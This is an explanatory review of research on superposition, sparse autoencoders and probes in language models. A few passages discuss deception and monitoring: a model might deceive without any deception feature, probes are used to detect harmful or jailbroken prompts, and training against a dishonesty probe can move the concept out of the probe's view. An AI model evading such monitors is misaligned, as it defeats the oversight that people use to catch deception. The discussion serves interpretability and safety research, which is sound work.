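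*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) questions whether the weekday circle is a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the point towards Sunday and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday. The later paper reproduced this in Llama-3.1-8B, but the shifts for clock times were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused similar shifts. Moving the point halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by about a minute at most, while a change of the same size outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

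Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation steadily around the circle in an early layer. The model's output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. When a sentence was ambiguous between two days, the activation stayed on the line from the centre to one of them, rather than between the two days, but moved inwards, by 21 to 27 per cent when the days were equally likely. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

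These results also fit a simpler description, in which each day is an ordinary one-dimensional feature whose strength reflects confidence. The seven features would share a plane, like those arranged in polygons in the toy models, and the superposition hypothesis would not need revising to account for weekdays. This description would not by itself explain the calendar order, but Gupta and colleagues note that correlations in the training text can produce circular arrangements.

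Weekdays are a poor test of continuity, though, because there are only seven of them. Quantities without natural steps, such as colours or probabilities, are better tests. A small transformer that Adam Shai and colleagues trained on an artificial process represents probabilities in a fractal pattern. Engels and colleagues cite this as a clear example of a feature that needs several dimensions.

### Computation that bypasses features

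Even features with several dimensions may not account for everything a network does. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak from a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version is that networks represent many things as directions, which Smith considers well supported. The strong version is that the whole computation works this way. Researchers often also assume that each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own. If the strong version and this assumption were both true, a long enough list of features would describe a model completely.

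Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that the world divides into simple concepts, much as Plaut and McClelland had. A longer list of features may also describe a model less well. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, it has six features, but a large dictionary might list nine coloured shapes and miss how the model combines colour and shape.

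Some variables may have a role only inside a calculation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which makes sense to someone who understands the program but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. A direction that represented such a counter in a neural network would probably look polysemantic to someone who examined only the texts that activate it.

Smith's most far-reaching argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it has searched through hundreds of possible continuations, and no single part of the program need contain the reason for the choice. Similarly, animals behave as if they were trying to spread their genes, though most have no representation of that goal. If a language model's deception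 came from many small tendencies, with no representation of deception itself, a search for a deception feature could fail even with a perfect dictionary.

AlphaZero's search shows that such knowledge is possible but doesn't show that language models contain much of it, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in their weights. The strong hypothesis is also hard to test. A reader of Smith's post pointed out in the comments that existing methods cannot distinguish a network that doesn't use features from one whose features people can't interpret. Smith replied that a mechanism that has a clear function but does not break down into directions would be evidence against the hypothesis, and cited the circles that Engels and colleagues had found. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that the title should have said the hypothesis "is wrong", and that far fewer researchers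 now held it.

Smith's argument is compatible with superposition, which may well be how networks store whatever they represent as directions. But it challenges Elhage and colleagues' proposal to show that a model is safe by listing all its features. Researchers could still identify a dangerous model by finding a direction for deception, but not finding one would prove little, because the model might deceive people without having such a direction.

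## Evidence on which explanation holds in trained networks

Superposition, features at an angle to the neurons, accidental sharing and noise can all produce a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, so finding more such neurons does not help to choose between these explanations. However, their predictions differ on other things that researchers can measure. Superposition requires a layer to represent more features than it has dimensions, and it predicts that a network with too few neurons will do better with more. Some researchers have also used it to explain why language models improve steadily with size and why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier.

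### Word pairs in the Pythia models

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for superposition in seven language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, simple classifiers limited to a few neurons in a layer. They chose 21 word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meanings differ from those of their separate words. They trained each probe to distinguish one pair from other pairs that shared only one of its words.

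Many single neurons did this almost perfectly. On a much wider range of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and to "International Coven", among many other things. Sums of neurons worked much better. Three neurons that all responded to "social security" had mostly different other triggers, so adding their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from all other text. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why:

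| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Unrelated phrase A | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Unrelated phrase B | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Neurons 1 and 2 each respond more strongly to some other phrase, but only "social security" brings the sum above 2.

Word pairs are especially easy to store this way because only one pair can end at any given word, so two pairs are never active at once and can't interfere in that way. The model only has to avoid confusing one pair with another, which a nonlinear function can do by filtering out weak signals.

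In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to have a single meaning, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. This difference fits the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, in which neurons went from representing one feature to representing several as features became rarer, and Chan's argument that training does little to align rare features with neurons. Setting the French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent in the smallest model, but a similar test in the largest model raised it by only 0.2 per cent.

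The weights provided more indirect evidence. Gurnee and colleagues worked out that a neuron detecting many word pairs in superposition should have large input weights and a strongly negative bias, and they found this combination much more often in the first quarter of the layers than in later layers. But the monosemantic neurons that Jermyn and colleagues trained also had negative biases, so these are not unique to superposition.

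None of this evidence shows how many features a layer has, and Gurnee and colleagues agree that conclusively demonstrating superposition requires showing that there are more features than neurons. They argue indirectly that language models must have more features, since GPT-3 probably encodes information about more people than it has neurons, roughly 5 million. But that figure covers all the model's layers, and a model need not have a separate feature for each person. It could represent a living female footballer with one neuron for "living", one for "female" and one for "plays football". Shi and colleagues point out that a sum of three neurons for a word pair could likewise combine several finer features.

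The early layers of these models spread some features over several polysemantic neurons, but the study also provides evidence that the neuron axes have special meaning. Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 neurons that best detected each word pair with the 50 best directions from randomly chosen axes, and the neurons did better. It is still an inference that the features outnumber the neurons.

### What the size of a dictionary can show

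Dictionary learning seems to offer the missing count of a network's features. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions. A year later, Templeton and colleagues trained one with 34 million directions on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. About 12 million of those directions were in use, according to Shi and colleagues.

The directions are also easier to interpret than neurons by some measures. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues in which dictionary units scored higher than neurons on two tests. One measured how well a language model's description of a unit predicted when that unit would be active, and the other measured how well single units detected known concepts.

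But researchers choose the size of a dictionary, and a large dictionary can work well even when a layer has few features. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle in a plane. A dictionary of 36 directions, spaced 10° apart, can approximate every point with a single active direction, and the squared error is less than 1 per cent of the squared length. The dictionary then has 18 directions per dimension for a single circular feature. Adding more directions would reduce the error without revealing anything new about the model.

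Large dictionaries may also contain near-duplicates. The Gemma Scope paper, which describes a public collection of over 400 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, notes that many of the dictionaries' directions probably overlap. The 12 million directions in use for Claude 3 Sonnet may therefore represent fewer than 12 million distinct features.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

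If dictionaries succeed because training has packed many learned features into a layer, they should fail on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of them. Some versions kept the trained token vectors, while others randomised everything.

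A language model described 100 units from each autoencoder and then used each description to predict where the unit would be active. In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model the curves overlapped. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations were often similar too. The difference between trained and random models was clearer at smaller sizes, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models.

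The only comparison model that scored near chance was one in which Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that the autoencoders for random models relied on tokens having fixed vectors. The Pythia models tested have about 50,000 tokens but at most 4,096 dimensions in the residual stream. With more than 12 tokens per dimension, the tokens are in superposition even before training.

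Random layers can pass this structure on. Multiplying a sum of feature directions by any matrix W gives

W(f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …) = f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂) + …

The strengths f₁, f₂ and so on stay the same, and only the directions change. A nonlinear function makes this less exact, but Heap and colleagues found that a small random network could even make its inputs look sparser. Good reconstruction from a few active units is therefore weak evidence that training created the features.

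Trained and random models did differ on another measure, which Heap and colleagues used to calculate how widely each unit's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. In random models, units mostly responded to one token or a few, such as "papers" or "small", so a description of such a unit can be very accurate without describing anything the network has learned.

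Tests with known answers also show the effect of training. Shi and colleagues report an experiment in which Karvonen and colleagues used dictionaries to reconstruct chess positions from a transformer trained on lists of moves. The best dictionaries scored 0.85 out of 1 on the trained model and 0.01 on a random one. Simple classifiers trained to detect the same properties of the board scored 0.98, so the dictionaries missed some of what the trained model represented.

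### Dictionaries that stay near their random start

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed every dictionary direction at its random starting value. In another, they fixed the encoder, which determines the inputs that activate each unit. In a third, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

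Most of the tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 directions. These are the main scores that Korznikov and colleagues give for restricted and fully trained dictionaries:

| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of predictions from unit descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with a single unit | 0.69 | 0.72 |
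| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

For the last test, they edited the model's representation of a city so that, for example, the model placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as its language.

These results are less damaging to dictionary learning than they may seem, because a restricted dictionary can still learn a great deal about the features. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start has turned by 37°. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, it can also reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start, whereas two random directions in a layer of this size typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

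Directions that could not move at all did worse on some tests. In one comparison, they explained 58 per cent of the variance, while the fully trained dictionary explained 85 per cent. They scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on changing facts. But they could still match the trained dictionary at detecting concepts with one unit. With tens of thousands of units to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. When the test allowed five units, the restricted dictionaries fell further behind, by 3 to 8 per cent of the trained dictionary's score.

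The result for changing facts also comes from only one of the three layers tested. Shi and colleagues note that in the other two, trained and restricted dictionaries all scored around 0.5, so the test could not distinguish them. Makelov and colleagues did find a difference in another experiment, where they tried to control which of two names GPT-2 chose when completing a sentence by editing a few dictionary units. A dictionary with fixed random directions did much worse than trained ones.

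Korznikov and colleagues also tested the reverse case, where superposition is certainly present. They created 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average, and trained dictionaries of exactly the right size. This gives 32 features per dimension, compared with two in the Conjecture team's test of 2022. They counted a feature as found if some dictionary direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it:

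| Type of autoencoder | All features equally common | Some features much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% found | 43% found |
| Three other types | Almost none found | 7–9% found |

TopK keeps a fixed number of units active for each input, while the other three types control sparsity less strictly. Those three were unsuccessful but still explained about 67 per cent of the variance when the features were equally common. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance but found almost only the most common features.

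The test was hard because the compressed-sensing formula k log(n/k) requires a width of about 100 before any constant factor, which was all the width available. The features were also independent, unlike those in real networks. Even so, the experiment shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss nearly all the features in superposition.

A successful dictionary is compatible with superposition but does not establish it. Good scores can also come from tokens in a random network, from a single feature spread over many directions, or from a very large number of units. Poor recovery is only weak evidence against superposition, since dictionaries can fail even when superposition has been built in.

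### Giving a network more neurons

A more direct approach is to change the number of neurons and observe the effect. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) added neurons without increasing the number of nonzero weights. They split each neuron into several, each receiving only some of the original inputs, and removed a few small weights to keep the total constant.

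The main example has 32 on-off inputs in eight groups of four. The correct answer is "yes" if all four inputs in at least one group are on. A network with eight hidden neurons reached 78.7 per cent accuracy. Splitting each neuron in two raised this to 99.4 per cent when inputs from the same group stayed together, and to 88.7 per cent when the inputs were divided at random.

Random splitting works because it separates two groups far more often than it keeps both intact in the same neuron. If each input goes to one of the two halves at random, all four inputs of a group land in the same half with probability 2 × (½)⁴ = 1/8, and two groups both land intact in the same half with probability 2 × (½)⁸ = 1/128. But some groups do not stay intact in any neuron. With eight original neurons, this happens to a given group with probability (7/8)⁸, or about a third, which may explain why random splitting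 helped less.

Kong and colleagues interpret the improvement as relief from superposition, but the original network already had enough neurons. One neuron can detect one group by computing

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3),

which is 1 if all four inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Eight such neurons solve the task perfectly without any sharing. Training simply failed to find this solution, as it did in Chan's small networks and some of those trained by Jermyn and colleagues. The main example therefore shows that mixed neurons can hurt performance, but not that a shortage of neurons caused the mixing.

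Their wider set of experiments fits superposition better. Splitting usually helped most when the network had few neurons, and with eight neurons the benefit grew as the number of groups rose to about 16, then levelled off. The features' capacity, as Scherlis and colleagues define it, also increased. The neurons' weight vectors became less similar, but this is less informative because it results partly from the splitting itself. Two halves of a neuron that share no inputs have perpendicular weight vectors.

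Kong and colleagues found similar improvements in image classifiers, again mostly in narrow ones. One classifier with 32 neurons, each split into four, matched an ordinary classifier with 1.2 times as many weights. In the image classifiers, grouping related inputs worked no better than dividing them at random. The benefit extended to wider classifiers when the number of image classes also increased. Since nobody knows the features in these classifiers, the experiments cannot show how many neurons became monosemantic. Kong and colleagues did not test transformers.

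The Pythia models allow a comparison closer to ordinary practice. The largest has about 524,000 neurons, over 40 times as many as the smallest. Under superposition, many word pairs should gain their own neurons in the larger models if the features stay the same. Gurnee and colleagues found that some facts and programming languages did become easier to detect with a few neurons, but that detection of word pairs and parts of speech changed surprisingly little. This result is still consistent with superposition, because larger models also learn rarer features and divide broad ones into narrower ones. Comparing models of different sizes therefore cannot replace an experiment that keeps the features fixed.

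### Scaling laws

A language model's loss falls predictably as the model grows, and *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) offers an explanation based on overlapping features. In its toy model, a network with weak superposition stores the most common features and drops the rest. The loss is the total frequency of the dropped features, so it depends heavily on the data. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^a, with a above 1, a network with m dimensions has a loss roughly proportional to 1/m^(a−1). Doubling the width reduces the loss by 29 per cent if a = 1.5 and by half if a = 2.

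With strong superposition, the network stores nearly all the features, and the remaining loss comes from interference between their overlapping directions. The squared dot product of two random unit vectors averages 1/m, where m is the network's width. If the learned directions are spread out similarly, doubling the width halves the interference, regardless of how quickly feature frequencies fall.

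The study compares this prediction with the losses of open language models. Shi and colleagues point out that the comparison treats each token as a feature and examines only the final step, which turns the last activation vector into predictions for all the tokens. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the number of dimensions, so overlap is unavoidable at that step. The comparison does not cover the intermediate layers, where the polysemantic neurons that need explaining are found. Weak superposition with a = 2 would also produce a loss proportional to 1/m, so the shape of the curve alone does not rule out weak superposition.

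### Adversarial examples in trained classifiers

Elhage and colleagues found that superposition made their toy models easier to fool. In 2026, Stevinson and colleagues studied the same effect in classifiers whose last layer gives each class a direction and scores the class by how far the activations extend along it. To make class a outscore class b, an attacker should change the activations along wₐ − w_b, the direction for a minus the direction for b.

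Overlapping directions also let features of other classes affect the result. Suppose five classes have directions forming a regular pentagon, numbered in order around it, and an attacker wants class 1 to outscore class 2, the true answer. Adding one unit of class 1's direction increases the difference between the two scores by 1 − 0.31 = 0.69, while adding one unit of class 5's direction increases it by 0.31 + 0.81 = 1.12. The attacker therefore gains most by adding the direction of a class that is neither the true answer nor the target. If the directions were perpendicular, adding class 5's direction would not change the difference.

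According to Shi and colleagues, the experiments on synthetic data supported this account in three ways:

- Attacks found by searching had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones.
- Attacks designed for one model fooled another between 5 and 98 per cent of the time, and did so more often when the two models had similar overlaps.
- When the layer was wide enough for the overlap to disappear, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

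The last result is the strongest because the experiment changed the supposed cause. But it also changed the width of the network, which may have affected the result in other ways.

Stevinson and colleagues then examined transformers trained on small photographs. Overlap between the class directions predicted the attacks better in networks with a narrower layer before the final readout. This is a correlation, and it concerns classes rather than the network's unknown features. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability in the narrow networks they studied, but leave open whether it is necessary.

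Studies of larger networks have reached different conclusions about whether superposition decreases when training makes a classifier more robust. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations of more robust image classifiers more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features from how evenly activity was spread over an autoencoder's units, and found that it sometimes increased with robustness. Both results depend on the autoencoders, so they are subject to the problems that Korznikov and colleagues found.

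### An experiment that could separate the causes

Shi and colleagues state that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model, and Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

Researchers could estimate the contributions by training many copies of one network on data with known features, changing one condition at a time and counting the mixed neurons. The explanations predict different results:

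| Cause | Mixed neurons as the layer gets wider | Another sign |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Mostly disappear once there are enough neurons for the features | The loss falls until that point |
| Features at an angle to the neurons | Remain | One rotation gives each feature its own axis |
| Accidental sharing | Decline in proportion to 1/width | Better starting weights reduce sharing at the same loss |
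| Noise during training | May remain | Less noise means fewer mixed neurons at the same width |
| A loss that rewards ambiguity | Decline as fewer features have to share | Squared error reduces mixing at the same width |

Width alone would not be enough to tell the causes apart, since three of the five predict a decline. The causes may also interact. For example, if noise makes accidental sharing more common, removing the noise would also reduce the sharing, and the contribution measured for each would depend on which one the researchers removed first.

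Nobody knows a language model's features in advance, but researchers could at least test whether one layer represents more features than it has neurons. They would need a list of more properties than the layer has neurons, and the properties could not be combinations of a few simpler ones. They would then have to recover each property from the layer and show that changing it inside the model changes the output as expected. Recovering the properties would not be enough, because Hänni and colleagues showed that many properties can be read even from random networks that don't use them. Gurnee and colleagues probed for just over 100 features, too few for this test, since each MLP layer of the smallest model they studied has 2,048 neurons.

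## The case that superposition is not the central obstacle

Superposition could be widespread in language models without being the main reason they are hard to understand. Some critics call it an old problem with a new name. Others argue that neurons work well enough in practice as units of analysis, or that efforts to overcome superposition have produced little of use. Still others think that other obstacles matter just as much, or that researchers shouldn't aim to understand a network fully.

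### An old problem with a new name

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, accused his own field of renaming a known problem in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023). Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had described "entangled" representations in 2012, in which neurons mix separate factors, such as an object's orientation and the lighting. By 2022 there was enough research on disentangling such factors to fill a survey. Casper complained that Olah and colleagues had mentioned this line of research only briefly in 2020, without a citation. SoLU, which makes neurons compete, also resembled older methods, and AlexNet had used a form of this competition in 2012. Casper thought the new terms might have isolated two groups of researchers from each other while they worked on the same problem.

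Elhage and colleagues had discussed disentanglement in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and Casper acknowledged that they did so more thoroughly than the 2020 work. They saw two differences between disentanglement research and work on superposition. First, disentanglement researchers mostly train models that generate images from a short list of numbers, and try to make each number control one factor. Those numbers have no privileged basis by default, so the aim is to create one. MLP neurons already have a privileged basis and many of them respond to one thing, so the question is why others don't. Second, disentanglement researchers often assume there are a few important factors, whereas under the superposition hypothesis there are a great many rare ones.

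How rarely the factors are active affects which methods can work. Suppose *a* and *b* are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, as many generative models assume. Then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and normal, so we cannot tell from the data which pair is the real one. If *a* and *b* are usually zero, the pairs look different, because the sum and difference both become nonzero whenever either *a* or *b* is active. Sparse coding relies on this difference. Elhage and colleagues added that a sum of many sparse features looks almost normal, so superposition may be part of why disentanglement is difficult.

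Casper was largely right about the history, and Thorpe's work shows that the debt to earlier research goes back further than 2012. But superposition could still be the main problem even if it is an old one. The charge of reinvention would count against its importance if older methods had already solved it, and Casper recommends the disentanglement literature without arguing that its methods can recover more features than a layer has dimensions. Readers also objected to the word "reinventing", and one argued that reframing a known problem is useful in itself.

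### Neurons may be good enough

Researchers moved from neurons to learned directions because they thought neurons were too mixed to work with. Aryaman Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that this happened too early. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb to match its subject, for example "have" and not "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, they scored every neuron's contribution on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the neurons with the highest scores and fixed all the others at their average activation. They then measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb on 40 new pairs:

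faithfulness = (preference with the circuit only − preference with nothing) / (preference in the full model − preference with nothing).

If the full model scores the correct verb 5 points above the incorrect one, the circuit alone scores it 4.6 points above, and a model with everything averaged scores it 1 point above, the faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. A second test averages out the circuit and keeps the rest of the model, which should remove the difference.

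About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits built from the units of sparse autoencoders were no smaller. According to Aryaman Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because the comparisons used the MLP layer's output, which has no privileged basis, instead of the activations of its neurons. Switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

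The other reason was the scoring method. A simple way to score a contribution is to multiply a value by its gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the value changes. This is inaccurate at nonlinear steps. Llama's activation function is x · σ(x), where σ(x) rises from 0 to 1. At x = 2 the output is 1.76, but the gradient times 2 is 2.18. Aryaman Arora and colleagues instead treated σ(2) = 0.88 as a constant, which gives exactly 1.76. With similar rules for the other nonlinear steps, the contributions add up correctly from one layer to the next. The usual alternative averages gradients over several points, which takes more computation and can be noisy in deep models.

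They also traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Of 257 neurons with high scores, they picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had reported something similar for arithmetic, where each neuron in a small set applies a simple rule to certain patterns of numbers.

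A small circuit does not show that its neurons have one meaning each. If a task needs 20 features and the model spreads each over 10 neurons, the circuit has 200 neurons even if every neuron also helps represent dozens of unrelated features. On a narrow task, the unrelated features are mostly inactive, so they cause little interference. Elhage and colleagues had pointed out this weakness of local explanations. Some of the descriptions also fit their groups loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group mainly responds to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un".

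Direct comparisons of neurons with dictionary units have had mixed results. Fereidouni and colleagues found in 2025 that the units were more monosemantic, while Chaudhary and Geiger found in 2024 that they were worse than neurons at separating facts about geography. Superposition, then, seems less of an obstacle to tracing one known behaviour than many had assumed. Aryaman Arora and colleagues recommend learning as much as possible from neurons before making assumptions about the true features. This advice does not help with claims about everything a model might do, and researchers originally wanted a list of features in order to make such claims.

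### Disappointing results from dictionaries

If superposition is the main obstacle, progress against it should make models easier to monitor and control. Casper had written down predictions of what Anthropic's next work on sparse autoencoders would achieve, and in *EIS XIII* (2024) compared them with Anthropic's paper on the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. An achievement predicted with probability p earned the paper 1 − p points if it happened and lost it p points if it didn't, so accurate probabilities would give an average score of zero. The paper scored −0.74. The score depends on Casper's expectations as much as on the paper, but it reflected a specific complaint that Anthropic had presented striking examples without showing that dictionaries beat other tools at finding and fixing problems.

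Google DeepMind's interpretability team made such a comparison in March 2025. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts to detect when a user was asking Gemma 2 9B for something harmful, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the new prompts included new jailbreaks, which are text added to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, and some harmful ones looked harmless. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the whole activation vector, was nearly perfect even on the new prompts. The best single dictionary unit did worse. Probes that used five or more units were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but transferred less well to new ones.

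The team had expected the opposite, because a probe with only a few meaningful units should pick up fewer coincidences in the training data. Retraining the dictionaries on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. The dictionaries were still useful for checking the data, since some units revealed that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets.

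Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested the same idea on 113 classification tasks. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, once from ordinary methods alone and once from a set that also included probes built from dictionary units. With plenty of training data, they picked dictionary probes for 14 tasks, and including these probes made average performance slightly worse. Including them did not help on average when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. The probes often did worse when the test data differed from the training data, for instance because the text was in another language. In one case, the eight units chosen to detect the phrase "living room" included one for materials used in scientific experiments.

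*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma models. Steering means changing a model's activations so that its text includes a chosen concept. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it. For steering, a language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, and is zero if any of them is zero.

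| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Dictionary unit with its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary unit chosen from labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The method in the second row takes the average activation vector of texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it. This simple direction beat the dictionaries at both tasks. But choosing a unit from labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the failure therefore came from matching units to concepts. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labels, which often describe single words and miss more abstract meanings.

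Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed this up by labelling units differently, matching each unit's activity with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange forums. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and adjusted the steering strength for each unit. On several forums, the units steered about as well as LoRA, a way of fine-tuning a model with a small set of extra weights, had done in *AxBench*, though prompting still worked better. Because they kept only the best matches, their result shows that some units represent a clear concept and affect the output accordingly, but not that most do.

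Dictionaries also have faults that better labels cannot fix. One is absorption, which the sparsity penalty encourages. Suppose the word "snake" activates two perpendicular features of strength 1, "begins with S" and "snake". Representing them with two units gives a penalty of 2, while a single unit that points along their sum gives a penalty of only √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore tends to build the first letter into the "snake" unit, and the unit for words beginning with S does not activate on "snake". Anyone relying on that unit would miss such words without warning.

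There also seems to be no single right dictionary. Larger dictionaries often split a unit into several narrower ones. Patrick Leask and colleagues showed in 2025 that narrow units can also be combinations of broader ones, breaking down a unit for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Newer designs may fix some of this, and the Google DeepMind team thought one of them, the Matryoshka autoencoder, was real progress on absorption.

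### A failed method or a wrong diagnosis

These results count against current dictionaries, but they bear much less directly on the superposition hypothesis. Sam Marks, who had used dictionary units to remove biases from classifiers, argued in reply to the Google DeepMind team that even a perfect dictionary might not beat an ordinary probe. Suppose a model has ten perpendicular features for ten kinds of harmful request, and each harmful prompt activates one of them with strength 1. A probe along the sum of the ten directions gives 1 for every harmful prompt and 0 for every harmless one, while a single unit of a perfect dictionary detects only a tenth of the harmful prompts.

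Neel Nanda, a member of the team, accepted that the probing result alone was not decisive. The change of view came from several failed applications, the known faults of dictionaries, and the difficulty of finding good uses for them. He still counted the gap against dictionaries, because either harmful intent is not a basic concept in the model or the autoencoders had failed to find it. In both cases, he argued, autoencoders were the wrong tool for a task that matters.

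Most of the autoencoders tested by Korznikov and colleagues failed on data that was certain to contain superposition, which suggests that an autoencoder's failure is only weak evidence against superposition. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni's group similarly considered it reasonable to pursue a more ambitious version of the method, but not to believe that current autoencoders work well. Successful dictionaries are also only weak evidence for the superposition hypothesis.

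The success of linear probes is another reason to doubt that superposition is the central obstacle. A probe finds a useful direction even if it overlaps with thousands of others, so someone with labelled examples of a concept does not have to resolve superposition first. Researchers still have to resolve it for concepts that nobody has thought of, or for which examples are unavailable. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes other limits of probes. They may be biased towards the contexts in their training examples, and a model may represent the same concept along different directions in different contexts. If developers punish a model whenever a probe detects dishonesty, training can also move the concept to directions that the probe does not read.

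### Obstacles that would remain

Even with a complete list of features, researchers would still have to work out how the features interact, and just 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs. Aryaman Arora and colleagues faced this problem when they traced the connections between the 1,000 most important neurons for choosing a verb. Their best method needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 per cent. They acknowledge that even the sets of neurons are too large for a person to interpret easily, and want better ways to group neurons and describe the groups.

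Casper argued that explaining a network's mechanism amounts to writing a program that does the same thing. Computer scientists have spent decades studying how to write programs automatically, and their methods still fail on large problems. On this view, researchers have explained small circuits because the programs were simple enough for a person to write, so these successes are weak evidence about tasks that need a neural network. One reader called the comparison possible but far from obvious, and pointed out that many sciences have learned from toy problems.

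A 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, fits Casper's worry. As Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) recount in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of the model involved in one task. When they slightly changed the task's format, those parts explained the model's performance less well.

Computation across many layers adds another difficulty. A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's contents but not its computation. Transcoders, a related method, learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input using many sparse units, and Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders extend this to several layers at once. But each replacement for a layer is imperfect. If 20 replacements in a row each preserved 95 per cent of the relevant signal and the errors did not cancel, about 36 per cent would remain.

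Some researchers therefore decompose the weights in place of the activations. Shi and colleagues treat this as a separate family of methods. In the simplest case, a weight matrix is a sum of components that each read one direction v and write to another direction u:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

If an input is perpendicular to v₂, removing the second component doesn't change the output. The aim is to find components that add up to the original weights, with only a few components mattering for any one input. Each component is then a step in the computation. If the components add up exactly, the decomposition has no error, unlike an imitation of the layer. Superposition is still a problem, because if v₁ and v₂ overlap, an input along v₁ also slightly activates the second component. Researchers therefore still have to separate real effects from interference.

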